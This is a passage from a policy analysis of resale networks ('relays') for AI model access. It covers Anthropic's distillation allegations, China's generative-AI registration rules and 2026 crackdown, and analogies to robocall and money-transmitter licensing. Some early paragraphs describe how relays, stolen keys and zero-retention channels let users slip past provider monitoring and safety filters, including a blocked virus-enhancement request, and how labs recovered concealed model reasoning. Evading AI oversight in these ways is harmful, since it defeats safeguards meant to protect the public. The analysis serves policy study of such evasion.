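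Approved channels can hide misuse as well. In May, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries. The platform disguised its location and used a service with zero data retention, which means no copy of the text is stored. Its developers bought their own access through relays. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the scientists still reached Claude through zero-retention partners. The developers also began using more permissive models from other companies for questions that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic stopped receiving the requests most likely to raise an alarm.

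Stolen keys shift suspicion onto their owners. One hacker, who attacked European political parties and news organisations, worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and blended the traffic with the owners' own. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that criminals who hijack and resell companies' AI access can leave a victim with a bill of over $100,000 in a day. Anthropic also found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold "cheap Claude access" but answered requests with a different model. The group installed software that stole customers' Anthropic logins, then sold the logins to other relays.

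Relays probably hide individuals better than they hide laboratories. Alibaba had to repeat the same instruction millions of times, and a provider can search every account for that instruction. Someone who asks about virology for an hour leaves no repeated instruction to find. The records therefore probably undercount misuse by individuals, and a customer code would help more with these cases than with distillation. The number of dangerous cases may still be small. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

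### How far to trust the evidence

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported American export controls. In February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports. It states its conclusions with "high confidence", but outsiders cannot check them because it has not published the request records behind them.

Relays make the attributions harder, just as they make misuse harder to trace. If accounts in one pool carried requests for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, Anthropic could not tell from the account and network address which company each request was for. It would have to rely on the content and technical details of the requests. Anthropic has not explained how it divided the traffic of shared pools.

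The totals also don't show how much of the use was distillation. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude for its own engineering as well. If each engineer's coding assistant made 500 requests a day, 6,000 engineers would produce 3 million, which matches Alibaba's peak. The instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning is better evidence of distillation. For Zhipu, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in a step that cleaned up Claude's reasoning for training, and attributed over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same ten days. It says that most of the 3 million also went to cleaning, but does not explain why the two counts differ.

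Still, parts of Anthropic's account are embarrassing to the company. Anthropic admits that Alibaba obtained 151 million exchanges despite Anthropic's defences, that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover reasoning it tries to conceal, and that a banned operator returned within days. A company that wanted only to look strong before a stock-market listing would have left these admissions out.

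The advisory provides some independent support for Anthropic's account, since the agencies can draw on intelligence and on several providers' reports. The agencies name StepFun, which Anthropic did not, and describe the distillation of rival providers' models. But SecureWorld notes that they cite industry disclosures of relay networks, and they repeat Anthropic's finding that MiniMax switched models within 24 hours. Where the two accounts share a source, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

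The advisory also contains an apparent error. NSA, CISA and FBI date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list as copied include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Distillation for later versions of V3 could explain why those models are listed, but it would fall outside the stated dates. Anthropic's report does not corroborate the agencies' claim that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5. The only attempt to extract data from Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards.

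The agencies write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. The Chinese embassy in Washington called similar accusations made by the White House in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. According to TechRadar, the embassy also said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. These replies do not address the details, though China's own inquiry into Moonshot and DeepSeek might.

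CyberScoop adds that American AI companies face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work without permission, and that distillation is common in legitimate research. Both points weaken the providers' moral complaint, but they don't affect whether the campaigns took place or relays carried them.

Zilan Qian raises a different objection, that official accounts mistake a broad consumer market for a tool of a few laboratories. If Qian is right, a ban written to stop distillation would mainly affect people who wanted help with their code.

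Defenders of the official account can reply that a relay's ordinary customers are useful to the laboratories. Their requests hide distillation, and their conversations are worth collecting. SenseTime bought such conversations, and MiniMax, on Anthropic's reading, set out to collect them. Both descriptions of the market can also be true, because most of a relay's customers could be students while most of its traffic came from a laboratory. A laboratory that sends 3 million requests a day generates as much traffic as 60,000 customers who send 50 each.

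Qian's evidence cannot show what share of the traffic comes from laboratories. Anthropic has closed relay accounts and could show this by publishing the share of their requests that it attributes to laboratories. So far it has published only the laboratories' totals.

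## China's registration rule and the 2026 crackdown on relays

A relay that serves customers in China usually breaks Chinese rules as well as Anthropic's terms. Since August 2023, China has imposed duties on anyone who offers generative AI to the public, and many of these services must also appear on an official list. China seems to have come as close as any government to testing registration for businesses that resell access to a model.

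### Filing and registration

The main text is the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), issued with six other government bodies. The Measures cover organisations and individuals that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China, including through an API. A relay therefore has the same basic duties as the company that developed the model. It must protect what its users type and may not illegally pass their records to anyone else. If it finds a user breaking the law, it must respond, for example by cutting off the service. It must also keep the records and report to the authorities. A licence for resellers might well contain the same duties.

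Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. A relay that sells raw API access to programmers could argue that it falls outside this category, although its customers can ask a model about politics as easily as about code.

Regulators now apply a lighter procedure, called registration, to apps built on somebody else's model. The Measures do not mention it. A guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains how the procedures relate to each other.

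| Procedure | Who needs it | Who handles it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Services whose algorithms can shape public opinion | National filing system | Details of the service and a self-assessment, within ten working days of launch |
| Model filing | Generative AI services that can shape public opinion | Provincial office, then the CAC | Security assessment |
| Registration | Public apps that call a filed model through an API or otherwise | Local office | The underlying model must already be on file |

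The cyber bureau of China's police ministry calls filing an admission procedure, according to the Chinese news report *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (IT之家, 2026). Filing works much like a licence for the model.

An app must also tell its users which model it runs on. According to the latest notice on filings from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), it should show the model's name and its filing or launch number prominently or on its product page. This disclosure rule is aimed at model substitution, but displaying a number does not prove which model wrote an answer.

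| Date | Services on file | Registered apps |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations averaged about 37 a month from January to August and 112 a month in September and October. The CAC did not explain the rise, which could have come from pressure on unregistered apps or from local offices clearing a backlog. The 2025 totals are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the August totals from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), and the October totals from the CAC's notice.

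### Why a seller of Claude cannot register

An app can register only if its model is already on file, so a relay for Claude or GPT could register only if someone could file those models. The Measures do not ban foreign models as such, but they provide that the CAC will have the relevant bodies block any service from abroad that breaks Chinese rules.

Foreign companies have completed filings. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026) gives several examples, and in each the applicant was the foreign group's Chinese legal entity. Mercedes-Benz's car assistant runs on a ByteDance model, Volvo's runs on ByteDance's Doubao, and BMW's also uses a Chinese supplier. Siemens filed a model in its own right in December 2025. Yicai, a business news outlet, reported in November 2026 that Apple had extended its filed AI service to tablets and laptops.

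None of the law firm's examples is a foreign frontier model, and the firm considers serving the Chinese public directly from a model abroad hardly practical. Anthropic would need a Chinese entity to take responsibility for what Claude writes, including anything that officials thought damaged the country's image. It would also have to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude China from their supported regions anyway.

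In *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (中国新闻周刊, China Newsweek, 2026), Shao Shiwei, a lawyer at the Shanghai firm Mankun, reaches the same conclusion for resellers. Shao advises anyone who wants to run a lawful aggregator to obtain the usual internet permits and sign agency agreements with Chinese model companies. Shao sees no fully compliant route for foreign models, because Claude and GPT have no lawful agents in mainland China.

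Even a relay that published its route, delivered the real Claude, checked every customer's identity and kept no logs could not register, because Claude is not on file. The relay could hardly file Claude itself, since it knows almost nothing about how Anthropic trained the model. China's registration rule therefore works as a ban on public resale of foreign frontier models, however well the seller behaves.

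The ban has a large exception, because the Measures do not apply to a company that uses generative AI without offering it to the public. Jincheng Tongda & Neal conclude that a multinational's Chinese staff can in principle use a tool supplied by headquarters if the company follows data and privacy laws. Lawyers disagree about whether sales to businesses count as public. Some would exempt a service for a fixed, closed group of corporate customers, while others think that a standard product sold to any company is public. On either view, the Measures would cover a relay that advertises to strangers, but apparently not Ant's staff, who reached Claude through a corporate account in Singapore. A student in Chengdu has no lawful seller to buy from, although the Measures do not penalize buyers.

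The penalties for sellers are mild unless another law applies. Officials can issue a warning, criticise the seller publicly, order it to correct the problem and, if it refuses, suspend the service. In the price formula, F would be close to zero for a relay that could reopen under a new address the next day.

One early success came through a private company. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT, explaining that the apps lacked the licences to operate in China. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) quotes the store's message to developers. An app store can do this because it controls developers' access to its customers. Relays later found customers through shopping sites, short videos and private chat groups.

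### From open sale to arrests

In early 2026 relay operators sold access openly. China Newsweek describes a wave of short-video advertisements, one offering "pure-blood Claude" at 7% of the official price. An operator the magazine calls Mo Li estimated that a relay cost 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $290 to $710) to set up. A factory worker with no programming background set one up by following a tutorial and took in 1,000 to more than 10,000 yuan a day in customer prepayments.

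The best-known criminal case is that of a Shanghai operator known online as Guapi. He announced in May that he was closing his relay, after Shanghai police had held him for 37 days for illegally obtaining API models and then released him on bail. Chinese police can normally hold a suspect for at most 37 days before prosecutors approve a formal arrest. Police must therefore have detained him by late April, at least six weeks before the state's public warning. He had repaid his illegal gains but still owed a fine, expected a conviction and could not refund his customers' prepaid balances.

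The press accounts do not give the formal charge. Shao thinks a relay that gets around a foreign provider's login checks, device checks or address limits may commit the Chinese offence of intruding into a computer system, or of supplying tools for it. If so, Chinese criminal law protects the access controls of American companies that refuse to sell in China. Shao expects an operator with 500,000 yuan in monthly sales and more than 10,000 users to face three to seven years in prison. Guapi's monthly sales had passed 50,000 yuan, a tenth of that, according to *AI中转站的生死一梦* (2026), a contributor's article on the technology site TMTPost.

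Mo Li, who split one account among sometimes dozens of people a day, thinks this is lawful and blames operators who fake requests, register accounts in bulk or use stolen cards. But it is hard to share an account that widely without hiding it from the provider, and hiding it is close to the conduct Shao describes.

On June 8 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, issued a public warning about relays. China Central Television's *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险* (2026) carries the text. The ministry identified four dangers:

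- A relay may store users' data without proper protection or sell it to AI companies for training.
- It may replace an expensive model with a weaker one or cut the computing power behind the answers.
- It may plant malicious code that steals keys and cloud credentials or takes control of the user's machine.
- It may send data abroad without the required assessment, exposing personal information, business secrets or even state secrets.

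The ministry did not call every relay illegal. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, notes that it saw both legitimate and unreliable operators in the market. The ministry acknowledged that relays fill a gap in the market, and it advised people to choose officially authorised platforms, remove sensitive details from their requests and change their keys regularly. It also asked the public to report relays that steal state secrets or otherwise threaten national security. The advice to use an authorised platform works for Chinese models, but someone who needs Claude has no such platform. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interpreted the warning as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from AI developers to the businesses between them and users.

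Some suppliers reacted within two weeks. An operator whom China Newsweek calls Tang Ke had learned that wholesalers would now accept only agents with an ICP, an official clearance for internet businesses. The magazine calls the ICP a filing, but the conditions it lists match China's commercial internet licence and include registered capital of at least 1 million yuan, 200 to 500 times what Mo Li thought it cost to open a relay. Tang Ke was building a new platform that would sell only officially authorised models, at higher prices than relays that rely on free credit charge.

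Pressure on relays had clearly grown by August, although the public record is thin. Tian Chang's *清查AI中转站* (2026), a commentary in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, describes a recent clear-out of relays that offered GPT and Claude. TMTPost reports that police and internet officials shut down some sites and took criminal measures against their operators. TMTPost also reports that a seller it calls Aze deleted all his accounts about two weeks after police took a fellow seller away for questioning, which would put the questioning in early August at the latest. Neither article gives an official number of cases.

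The CAC's published totals do not fill that gap. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc mạnh tay dọn rác mạng* reports that a national campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改* (2026) dates the announcement to September 2. The ministry had mentioned this campaign in its June warning, but the 2,400 sites and apps cannot be assumed to be closed relays. None of the cases VietTimes lists involves a relay. They involve fake disaster footage, deepfakes, violent or sexual material and harm to children.

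### How many relays closed

The only estimate of the effect comes from TMTPost, which reported that people in the trade believed 60% to 70% of the relays that could be found online in May had disappeared three months later. A security team cited in the same article rechecked a group of relays after half a year and found more than 70% of their web addresses dead. Many small relays shut down after one to three months, keep their customers' prepayments and reopen under another name.

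These two figures allow a rough estimate of the extra closures during the crackdown. If 70% of relays close within six months at a steady rate, about 45% close within three. So of every 100 relays open in May, about 45 would have closed by August without a crackdown, while the traders' estimate implies that 60 to 70 did. That makes about 15 to 25 extra closures per 100. The true figure could be lower, because more than 70% of the sites had closed in half a year, or higher, if the security team's half-year overlapped with the crackdown. Both figures also leave out relays that opened in the meantime.

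Chinese officials did not cause all the extra closures either. Anthropic introduced identity checks in April and banned large pools of accounts that summer. TMTPost lists mass bans by providers among the three usual reasons relays close, along with official shutdowns and owners quitting out of fear. Outsiders cannot tell whether a relay that closed in July had lost its accounts or had an owner who feared arrest.

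It is also impossible to say whether the risk of prison pushed up relay prices, because nobody seems to have published prices from the same relays before and after the August clear-out. One arrest had evidently not ended the price war. In June, about two months after police detained Guapi, Mo Li told China Newsweek that rivals were charging as little as 3% of the official price.

The later scans show that the trade survived. Chinese addresses were still exchanging data with relays in the United States in late August, so the blocking that the Measures provide for had not cut those connections. Team Cymru's count of relay servers, which Help Net Security reported on September 23, had passed 80,000. But no comparable scan exists from the spring, so the count does not show whether the trade had shrunk or grown. It also covers servers worldwide, including those whose owners have never had a customer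 in China.

Movement abroad is just as hard to measure. Chinese relays already ran on foreign servers before the crackdown because they needed an address that American providers would accept. An owner could move from Shanghai to Singapore and keep the same server, so a scan would show no change. Su Ning, an operator interviewed by China Newsweek, was already working overseas and was shifting from text models to tools for video and image makers. Police pressure inside China gives owners a reason to leave, but one example cannot show how many did.

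The crackdown pushed some sellers towards lawful business. Tang Ke's new platform is one example, and China Newsweek also cites the founder of an aggregator with more than 300 models, all officially authorised. Supporters of licensing hope for this shift, but it happened where sellers had something lawful to switch to, mainly Chinese models.

### What filing did not catch

China's police have also inspected AI models and services that had completed filing or registration. The police ministry's cyber bureau published the results of its 2026 checks on December 6. Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data. More than 200 services lacked proof that they had met China's basic cybersecurity standard. Some companies' privacy policies did not match what they did with users' data. The bureau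 did not say how many companies it had inspected.

The bureau also found that many companies that build on other developers' models had never registered because they assumed the developer's filing covered them. It said that anyone who calls a model through an API and offers the result to the public must register separately and assess the security of their own service. These companies were not anonymous relays, and they used models already on file, so registering would have been fairly simple. Many still had not registered after more than two years, which suggests that few businesses will do so unless officials or suppliers check.

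According to IT之家, the bureau warned that filing "is not proof of safety" and criticised most operators for focusing on stopping models from writing the wrong things. Few could show that they controlled where data went or how anyone used it. The rule has the same weakness, because much of China's filing system concerns what a model may write, while the hidden harm from resale lies mostly in where a request goes and who keeps a copy.

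In September, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, citing The Information, reported that the CAC had sent officials to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot to interview executives and staff. The inquiry concerned Anthropic's claim that the two companies had secretly passed their customers' conversations to Claude. Beijing feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States, and that the companies might have broken China's data security laws. The newspaper reported no finding or penalty.

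Both companies run public chatbots, which the filing rules are meant to cover. If Anthropic's account is right, checking the model's name or filing number would not have told a customer where the request went. The regulator appears to have learned of this from an American company's report rather than from an inspection. Officials in the reseller's own country could examine its servers and contracts, but in this case only the provider at the receiving end could see both the requests and their origin.

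### Leaks, fraud and lost access

The fraud and malware that the state describes are real. Researchers have caught relays delivering the wrong model, inflating bills and stealing credentials. But fraud justifies acting only against dishonest sellers. A licence that required relays to deliver the real Claude and open their accounts to inspectors would deal with fraud at least as well as a ban.

Data leaving the country is a better argument for a ban, because even an honest relay sends its customers' text abroad. Shao notes that Chinese data law has no exemption for small relays, and that above a certain volume they need a security assessment, a standard contract or a certificate before they export data. However, a company whose staff use Claude through a foreign subsidiary sends its source code abroad too, and the Measures do not restrict that use, although data law still applies. Large companies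 can hire lawyers to obtain clearance, while individual relay customers depend on a seller who probably never applied for it.

Tian makes the case for the people who lost access, noting that small developers, smaller companies and researchers had long relied on relays for programming, testing products and selling abroad. As relays close, these customers can switch to Chinese models, set up a lawful foreign entity or pay more to comply. A firm that relied on one relay may see its own product stop working. Tian accepts that building a business in a legal grey area was always risky, and calls for a balance between control and openness, rather than for relays to be left alone.

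TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* suggests that the warning is part of a wider Chinese effort to reduce dependence on American technology. The Measures do encourage home-grown AI, and a crackdown on Claude relays helps Chinese companies that sell rival models. The ministry's stated reasons could still be sincere, since its concerns about data match those behind the inquiry into two of China's leading AI companies.

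How much customers lose depends on how well Chinese models can replace the American ones. According to OpenRouter figures cited by China Newsweek, Chinese models accounted for 14.19 trillion of the 36.1 trillion tokens used there in the first week of June, or 39%. OpenRouter offers both Chinese and American models, so many people with a free choice evidently find the Chinese ones good enough. Jiang reports that Chinese developers nevertheless kept looking for American models because the American ones were better at programming, so programmers who work alone or in small firms probably lose the most.

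## Licensing of middlemen in telephone and payment services

Sellers of Claude cannot register on China's list, so it gives no evidence of what relays would do if they could. Two American systems are a closer test. Companies that pass on other firms' telephone calls, and businesses that pass on other people's money, can register or obtain a licence if they meet the conditions. In both trades, as in the resale of model access, a middleman can hide the customer from the company that delivers the service. The comparison is imperfect because neither trade works quite like the sale of tokens.

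### The robocall database

The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that a robocall is a machine-dialed call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Many robocalls, such as payment reminders, are lawful, but fraudsters also use them to reach millions of people cheaply. A fraudulent call may start at a small internet telephone company and pass through several others before a carrier such as Verizon delivers it. Verizon can see which company handed it the call, but not who placed it.

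In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, opened the Robocall Mitigation Database. Every company that provides voice service must file an entry, including resellers with no network of their own. The entry identifies the company, its managers and its affiliates, and explains how the company keeps illegal calls off its network. A company officer must sign the entry under penalty of perjury.

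The company must also know its customers and take reasonable steps to ensure that firms that pass it calls are not sending large volumes of illegal ones. It must answer within 24 hours when officials or the industry's tracing group ask where a call came from.

The FCC enforces these duties mainly through other carriers, which may accept calls directly only from companies in the database. If the FCC removes a company, the others must refuse its traffic. In March 2026 the FCC removed Belthrough, which had ignored its investigators. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) notes that this broke Belthrough's sworn promise to cooperate. The FCC also pursues carriers that accept traffic they should refuse. In April it proposed to fine Voxbeam for carrying calls from a foreign company not in the database.

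Fines alone would achieve little. The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025) reports that the government collected no penalties in 2024 under the main robocall statute. That year the FCC fined Steve Kramer $6 million for robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in a primary, then had to refer the unpaid fine to the Justice Department. Removing a company from the database works even if it has no money and its owner cannot be found.

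The Industry Traceback Group, led by a telecommunications trade association, traces suspected illegal robocalls. It asks the carrier that delivered a call which company handed it over, then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the source. According to the Industry Traceback Group (2025), traces averaged 4.9 steps in 2024, so an average trace would take about five days if every company used its full 24 hours. The group completed or attempted 3,606 traces that year and identified 714 companies, 275 of them for the first time. Seventy-seven companies had failed to answer three or more requests. In 69% of completed traces, the caller received a warning or lost service, down from 84% in 2023.

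### False and empty entries

In August 2025 the FCC (2025) removed from its Robocall Mitigation Database (RMD) 185 companies that had kept deficient entries after repeated warnings. It removed over 1,200 more later that month. *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs*, by TransNexus, a seller of call-protection software, puts the two batches at about 13.7% of the entries then on file, which implies a total of roughly 10,100. The FCC (2026) removed another 14 companies in September 2026 and gave other carriers two days to block them.

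The database soon grew again. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a July proposal to tighten the rules, counts over 11,000 entries, although at most about 8,700 remained after the August removals. Some of the new filers were probably honest. The FCC had reminded mobile resellers in February that they had to file, and its staff have seen businesses file unnecessarily because a supplier insisted. Anthropic might similarly tell every app maker to register as a reseller, and officials would then have to look for relays among thousands of ordinary businesses, such as tutoring companies.

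In other entries, one company had uploaded an unrelated tax document instead of its plan for stopping illegal calls, and another had used the personal details of an unconnected person. The FCC suspects that some people file dummy entries so that a removed company can immediately resume trading under a new name. One Owl Telecom shared staff, network addresses and customers with two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters.

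Entries are also unreliable on whether a company has adopted caller ID authentication, a system in which carriers attach a digital signature to each call. Companies reported at least partly adopting the system in 6,689 entries, but the official list of authorised signers had only 2,143 names. The FCC is asking whether some companies share credentials. The consumer group US PIRG found that only 44% of phone companies had installed the required software and adopted anti-robocall policies by late September 2025, down from 47% a year earlier, CBS News reports.

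Registered companies also carry illegal calls. The Idaho Attorney General's *Attorney General Labrador Begins Phase 2 of Operation Robocall Roundup* describes an investigation by state officials into large carriers whose networks had repeatedly appeared in call traces since 2019.

The FCC's proposal would make the database more like a licence. Staff could hold back a suspicious entry before publishing it, and the FCC is considering whether to require a bank's letter of credit, which it could draw on to collect fines. This would be a form of Shavell's minimum-assets requirement. The FCC expects the bank's own checks to screen out some bad applicants, and a removed owner would need a new letter to return under another name.

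### Illegal calls before and after

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints of unwanted calls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 5.0 million in fiscal 2021 | 2.1 million in 2024, 2.6 million in 2025 |
| Complaints to the FCC about recorded or automatically dialled calls and junk faxes | 38,657 in 2020 | 33,137 in 2024 |
| All robocalls, estimated by YouMail | 52.8 billion in 2024 | 52.5 billion in 2025 |
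| Spam robocalls per month, reported by US PIRG | 2.14 billion in 2024 | 2.56 billion in 2025 |

The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book for Fiscal Year 2025* contains the figures most favourable to the database. Carriers had to start refusing calls from unlisted companies on September 28, 2021, two days before that fiscal year ended. Complaints fell by 39% the following year. But carriers were introducing caller ID authentication and better blocking software at about the same time, and some people may have stopped complaining.

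The number of robocalls hardly changed. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates the total from the calls its users receive. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that YouMail's annual estimates, which include lawful reminders, stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years. US PIRG's *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) found that spam calls alone were at a six-year high. *Still getting robocalls?* (Keane, 2025) gives the monthly averages in the table.

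After the August 2025 removals, monthly robocalls fell from just over 4.3 billion in July to a low of about 3.8 billion in October. By July 2026 they were back at 4.35 billion, according to YouMail's *U.S. Robocalls Continue Upward Trend as Consumers Received More Than 4.3 Billion* (2026). The removals may have helped for a few months, or the dip may have had another cause. The FCC is asking the public how to separate the effect of its rules from that of other measures.

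Arrests have a clearer record in one case. Bercu (2025), who directs the tracing group, told a Senate committee that raids on call centres in India led to an 85% fall in robocalls impersonating the American tax agency in 2016, five years before the database opened. Tracing can lead police to the people who place the calls, whereas removal cuts off only the company that carried them.

Callers have also changed their routes. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that about half of traces ended abroad in 2020, compared with fewer than 10% in 2025. However, the companies in the traces report their own country, and the FCC believes that some foreign firms rent a server or a shared address in the United States to look American. More than 30 new companies a month appeared in the 2025 traces, most of them listed with a US location.

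USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls and Call-Based Fraud* describes how fraudsters moved to SIM boxes, devices that place calls through many mobile SIM cards, after other routes became harder. A call from a SIM box reaches the network as an ordinary subscriber's call, so no carrier can refuse it for coming from an unlisted company. Relays already work in much the same way, through accounts that look like any other customer's.

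### Money transmitters

A money transmitter accepts money from one person and delivers it to another, as Western Union does. In the United States it must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and renew every two years. It must also run an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records and report suspicious transfers. The registration form is short, and FinCEN does not vet the applicant as a licensing authority would.

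States do the vetting, and nearly all of them require a separate licence. Examiners check the owners' backgrounds and inspect the books. State regulators published a model law in 2021 that many states have adopted at least in part. It requires a net worth of at least $100,000, a bond that is normally between $100,000 and $500,000, and safe assets equal to everything the company owes its customers. A transmitter with a $100,000 bond in each of 40 states would pay $80,000 a year for its $4 million in bonds, assuming a 2% premium, plus the cost of lawyers and examiners. A single national licence for AI resellers would avoid much of this expense.

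Most customers of money transmitters deal with an agent, often a corner shop. A shop that acts only as an agent does not have to register with FinCEN. Instead, the transmitter must keep a list of its agents, update it every year and monitor them, and it is responsible for what they do. A similar rule could make Anthropic or Amazon responsible for the resellers they approve, much as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies check their foreign resellers.

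Responsibility for agents can be expensive. In 2017 Western Union agreed to forfeit $586 million and admitted that it had failed to act against agents who helped fraudsters collect victims' money. It was licensed throughout and had received more than 500,000 fraud complaints over about a decade. Licensing did not prevent the frauds, but the complaints and transfer records showed which agents had paid out the money.

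Federal law also makes it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to run a money transmitting business without registering or without a required state licence. For a missing state licence, prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner knew the law required one or that any of the money came from crime. Courts can confiscate money involved in the offence, so the penalty grows with the business. A law on AI resale could likewise let anyone apply for a licence and make it a crime to operate without one.

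Some companies abroad can be prosecuted for unlicensed money transmission. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that operated outside the United States but had many American customers, pleaded guilty in 2023 to charges that included this crime and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Binance had reason to settle because it wanted to stay in business and needed access to banks and dollars. The owner of a small relay who can reopen under another name has much less reason to do so.

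### Closed accounts and informal transfers

Nobody knows how many money transmitters operate without a licence. The US government acknowledged in 2005 that only a fraction of the businesses covered by the federal rules had registered, although many of the unregistered ones were probably agents, which don't have to register.

Informal transfer has continued. In 2025 FinCEN published an analysis of about 137,000 reports, mostly from banks, that described roughly $312 billion in suspicious transactions linked to Chinese money laundering networks between 2020 and 2024. Some of these transactions may have been legitimate, and not all of the money went through unlicensed transmitters. But FinCEN identified one source of demand that has little to do with American licensing, which is China's limit on how much foreign currency its citizens can buy each year. Some who want more get dollars from these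 networks, which obtain them from drug traffickers. Severe penalties have not ended this trade, whose customers have no lawful alternative, and a student in Chengdu who wants Claude is in a similar position.

Banks screen money transmitters roughly as carriers screen telephone companies. In 2005, American regulators told banks to confirm that a transmitter had registered and held its state licences before giving it an account. Small transmitters bring a bank little revenue and a risk of large fines, so many banks closed these accounts whether or not the transmitters had done anything wrong. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, more than a quarter of the transfer companies that responded, and almost half of the agents, could no longer get banking services.

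In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 12 money transmitters that served Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. All 12 had lost some banking relationships in the previous ten years. Some, including all four that served Somalia, had turned to other channels such as cash couriers, so rules meant to make money traceable had pushed some lawful transfers into cash.

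AI providers could react as the banks did. If a law fined Anthropic for every relay it failed to notice, the cheapest response would be to close any account that looked shared, including those of small aggregators and app makers. A legislature could reduce this risk by protecting from fines any provider that checked the official list and acted promptly on warnings. Banks had guidance on what to check, but that guidance did not protect them from penalties if a transmitter they served later turned out to be laundering money.

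### Model access on four points

| Point | Telephone calls | Payments | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a gatekeeper refuse unregistered traffic? | Yes, when it comes from a company | Banks can close accounts, but some transmitters use personal ones | Yes, if the provider recognises the reseller |
| Can anyone trace the origin? | Usually, one company at a time | Usually, unless the money moves as cash or through informal networks | Only as far as the relay's account |
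| Does inspection see the harm? | Often, because victims complain | Largely, because missing money shows in the books | Partly; copied logs leave little trace |
| Can the law reach sellers abroad? | Indirectly, through American carriers | Yes, if they need dollars or American customers | Indirectly, if they need the provider's approval |

Anthropic is in one respect better placed than Verizon to refuse traffic, because every genuine request for Claude ends at Anthropic or at one of a few cloud companies it has approved. But telephone companies connect to one another under contract, so Verizon knows which firm is handing it a call and can look the firm up, whereas a relay signs up for Claude as a programmer, or as several thousand programmers. A list of licensed resellers would help Anthropic check a company that asked for a bulk contract, but it would not help with an account whose holder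 denied reselling.

The FCC has faced a milder form of this problem and asks in its proposal whether companies can be unaware that a customer resells their service. It is also considering letting firms state that they are end users and explain why. A model provider could ask every large customer to declare that it is either an end user or a listed reseller. The declaration would not reveal who is lying, but a false one would give the provider an easy reason to close the account and might help a prosecutor prove fraud.

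Telephone calls can be traced because each company records who passed it the call and must by law answer trace requests. Payment rules go further for transfers of $3,000 or more, requiring the sender's name and address to accompany the payment order. A licensed AI reseller could accept a duty like the telephone one without storing any prompts. It would record the time and customer number for each request, and would have 24 hours to identify the customer after Anthropic reported a dangerous request.

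A relay would ignore the question, and the trace would end at an account opened with someone else's passport. Closing that account would achieve little, because the relay has others. A duty to reply would therefore help most with resellers that want to keep a licence but have a few dangerous customers.

Information from a middleman is also only as reliable as the middleman. According to TransNexus, in about 75 of the 2025 telephone traces, a call with a false number carried the highest level of signature, which is supposed to mean that the signing company knows the caller has a right to use the number. About 45 traces involved such calls from a hacked calling platform. A reseller's customer codes could fail in the same ways.

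A state examiner can find a shortfall at a money transmitter by comparing what it owes its customers with the assets it holds. An examiner could use a reseller's token accounts in the same way. Someone who receives a fraudulent call or whose transfer goes missing also has a reason to report it, whereas a company whose code leaks through a reseller's logs may never notice.

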